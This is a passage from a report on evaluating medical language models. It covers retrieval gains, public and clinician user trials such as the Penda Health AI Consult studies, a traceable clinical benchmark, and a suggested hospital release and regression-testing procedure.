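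### What small gains from retrieval imply

When retrieval adds little to a strong model, this is probably sometimes because the model already knew what was in the documents. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japanese licensing exams. These models evidently knew most of the material the exams cover.

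But those scores leave only 22 to 35 wrong answers per model, so even perfect retrieval could add at most about 4 points. Three of the four models also did significantly worse on questions with images, where retrieved text may not help. A small gain on this exam is therefore weak evidence of how much retrieval would help on other questions.

A small gain can also come from a poor search, or from passages that correct some answers and make others wrong. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the right guideline section directly, its accuracy rose more than twice as much as with the search results. Someone who saw only the smaller gain would have overestimated how much of the guideline DeepSeek already knew.

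Large gains are also ambiguous, because a retrieved passage can cue a fact the model has already stored. A developer can check by removing the key fact from the passage, for example by blanking out the dose and leaving the surrounding text. If the model fills in the right dose, the fact was in its weights and the passage only cued it. If it can't, or gives a different dose each time, it probably needs the document.

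## Testing the system on real questions and real users

A model can have all the knowledge a case requires and still give poor advice to someone who leaves out an important detail. Exam questions supply those details. In the question about painful urination, the examiner has already taken the man's history, ordered the tests and narrowed the causes to four. A real patient might write only that it hurts to urinate and not mention his trip abroad. His doctor would also need a plan, including which drug to give, whether his partners need treatment and when he should come back. A method that adds five points on exams may not help a patient who omits details or a doctor who needs a plan.

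*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on how urgently to seek care, includes the message "I feel dizzy." The best reply asks for the missing details and adds a brief safety warning. If the user reports weakness on one side of the body, the right advice is emergency care. If the user instead reports skipping a meal and recovering quickly, home care may be enough. The exams used to tune prompts don't require the system to ask for such details.

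The format of a test also affects the result. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), that figure comes from four case descriptions. When six other models answered the same four cases, they underestimated the urgency 16.7% to 50.0% of the time, depending on the wording and the required form of the answer.

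### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy drops when ordinary people use a model. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

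Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering), or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group had 301 to 343 people and gave 600 responses. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose an action and named the medical conditions they based it on.

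| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

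The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

Accuracy in identifying conditions first fell during the conversation, when the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often, on average, than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

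Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were right. Participants then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions.

The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so even with perfect communication, many participants would have received the wrong advice.

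Tests without human users did not predict these results. On 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them, and in several cases models scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

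The three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better on their own. Participants were also acting out common illnesses, so someone who is actually ill might describe the symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to. Both points make the present size of the losses in communication uncertain, though they don't eliminate those losses.

### Which losses the methods could repair

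Voting can't recover a symptom that the user never mentioned, because every run receives the same incomplete message. Retrieval can't supply it either, although a guideline passage might list the warning signs to ask about. The obvious remedy is to prompt the model to ask questions before it advises, though fine-tuning could teach the same habit. *ELICITED* (2026), which examines the questions models ask simulated patients during triage, suggests that medical pretraining may help a model ask the important questions early, but offers this only as a possible explanation.

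Voting might have helped with the two headache messages if the model usually recommended emergency care. For users who choose badly among several suggestions, a prompt could require one clear recommendation and the reason for it. Making more of the suggestions correct would also help. Command R+ users, who had web search, did not do visibly better than the other groups, but they also had a different model, so the comparison is weak evidence about retrieval itself.

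*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot designed to ask for missing information. The chatbot was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted through prompt changes and reinforcement learning. In an early version, the prompt simply told the model to ask four to ten questions before answering. For the final comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with the adapted chatbot and the original, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the adapted one more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation.

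The ratings are encouraging, since people might have found the questions annoying, but they don't measure whether anyone reached a better decision. The two chatbots differed in prompt, training and screen layout, so the trial can't show whether a prompt alone would have been enough.

### A prompted model in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians know better than patients which details matter, so they may be easier to help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it using GPT-4o without any medical fine-tuning. The prompt contained information about the clinics, a summary of relevant guidelines and a few examples of each type of alert.

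Whenever the clinician finished a field such as the diagnosis, the program sent the notes so far to the model. A green reply meant no concern, a yellow one offered optional advice, and a red one opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge but could overrule. Penda put much of its work into deciding when the program should interrupt. Early prompts triggered too many red alerts about missing history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It also added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. Penda chose a faster model over a reasoning model because it was hard for clinicians to act on advice that arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient.

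Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians and compared almost 40,000 visits across 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

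Together, the two columns imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. The raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote better notes could seem to give better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

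The tool's effect depended on more than its prompt. Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access, which showed how many red alerts they would have left unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda then coached clinicians and told each one how they compared with colleagues, and the tool's effect grew.

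*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 Penda clinicians, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients. Treatment failure was defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care or suffering a safety event within 14 days. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group.

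The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some control clinicians may already have learned from the tool. The AI group did write better notes, with 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. The model cost four cents per patient.

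Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4%. Like the public, clinicians left much of the model's good advice out of their final decisions. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

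### Checking the support for an answer

Clinicians are more likely to act on advice, and to catch bad advice, if they can see its basis. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that scores both an answer and the support for it. Physicians divided each expected answer into separate criteria, linked every medical claim in the criteria to the exact passage behind it, and recorded the version of the source document.

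In one case, the model receives the laboratory report of a patient with fatty liver disease, but no specific question. A full answer must pick out the relevant results, calculate a standard score for liver scarring, state the guideline's threshold and its source, apply the threshold to the patient and recommend a next step. The final score is the points earned divided by the points available, but any listed dangerous error, such as a changed laboratory value, reduces it to 0.

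| Type of item | Number of items | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a guideline | 319 | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Short scenario with a stated question | 852 | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real laboratory report with no stated question | 365 | 0.182 to 0.447 |

On the laboratory reports, the models averaged 0.770 for picking out the relevant information, but only 0.165 for stating the right rule with its source and 0.160 for the recommendation. The 0.165 probably understates the models' ability, because the prompts asked them to interpret the case but didn't ask for sources. In addition, most of the expected sources were Chinese guidelines, so an answer based on an equivalent international guideline might lose points. The low score for recommendations is harder to attribute to the test's design. No doctors took the test, so there is no human score to compare any of these results with.

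OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory reports and seventh on the short scenarios. As in the earlier comparison with general models, its rankings don't isolate the effect of retrieval.

The links to sources also make the test easier to maintain. When a guideline changes, the test's owner can look up which criteria depend on the old version and recheck only those. Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tried this with an actual guideline revision.

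### A release procedure

A hospital can't count on published trials to cover the version it plans to use. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of randomised trials evaluated a model family that its developer had discontinued. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that there is no framework for continued evaluation of medical and general models. A hospital therefore needs its own procedure, and the evidence above suggests the following one:

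1. Collect a fixed set of local cases, with identifying details removed. Include incomplete messages where the right reply is a question, and hide some cases from whoever writes the prompt.
2. Have clinicians list what a good answer to each case must contain and must avoid. They should grade each possible error by the harm it could cause and record the guideline version behind each judgment.
3. Count omissions as errors, since they made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test.
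4. Report results for each task and patient group, because a prompt that helps with choosing tests can hurt differential diagnosis.
5. Let the intended users work through some cases with the system, and score their final decisions.
6. Run the system silently on live cases, then release it to a small group.
7. Repeat the fixed cases after every change of model, prompt or guideline, and save the exact version of each.

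For incomplete messages, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests scoring whether the model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan and leaves a summary a clinician can use.

The number of cases limits which error rates the test can rule out. If 50 cases produce no severe errors, the true rate could still be almost 6%. With 300 cases and no severe errors, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

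An average can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose a system answers 380 of 400 cases correctly, or 95%, but 10 of its 20 errors are among the 40 cases involving pregnant patients. Its accuracy is then 75% for them and 97% for everyone else. With 40 cases, the margin of error for the pregnant patients is about 13 points, which is smaller than the 22-point gap.

### When a model update breaks the prompt

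Suppose a clinic uses a model to flag notes that contain a dangerous error. The model missed too many of these notes, so a developer added "If in doubt, flag the note" to the prompt. The provider then replaces the model with a newer one that follows this instruction more literally. The invented results below are for 200 notes, 20 of which contain a dangerous error.

| Set-up | Dangerous errors caught | Good notes flagged | Flags that are right |
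|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, tuned prompt | 17 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 49% |
| New model, same prompt | 19 of 20 | 72 of 180 | 21% |
| New model, added sentence removed | 19 of 20 | 14 of 180 | 58% |

The new model is better at the task, but with the old prompt almost four in five of its flags are false, and clinicians would soon ignore them. The update would have passed a test that counted only missed errors. In this example, deleting one sentence from the prompt fixes the problem. The developer should look for such a fix using the development cases, then confirm it on the hidden ones. Meanwhile, the clinic should stay on the old version for as long as the provider offers it.
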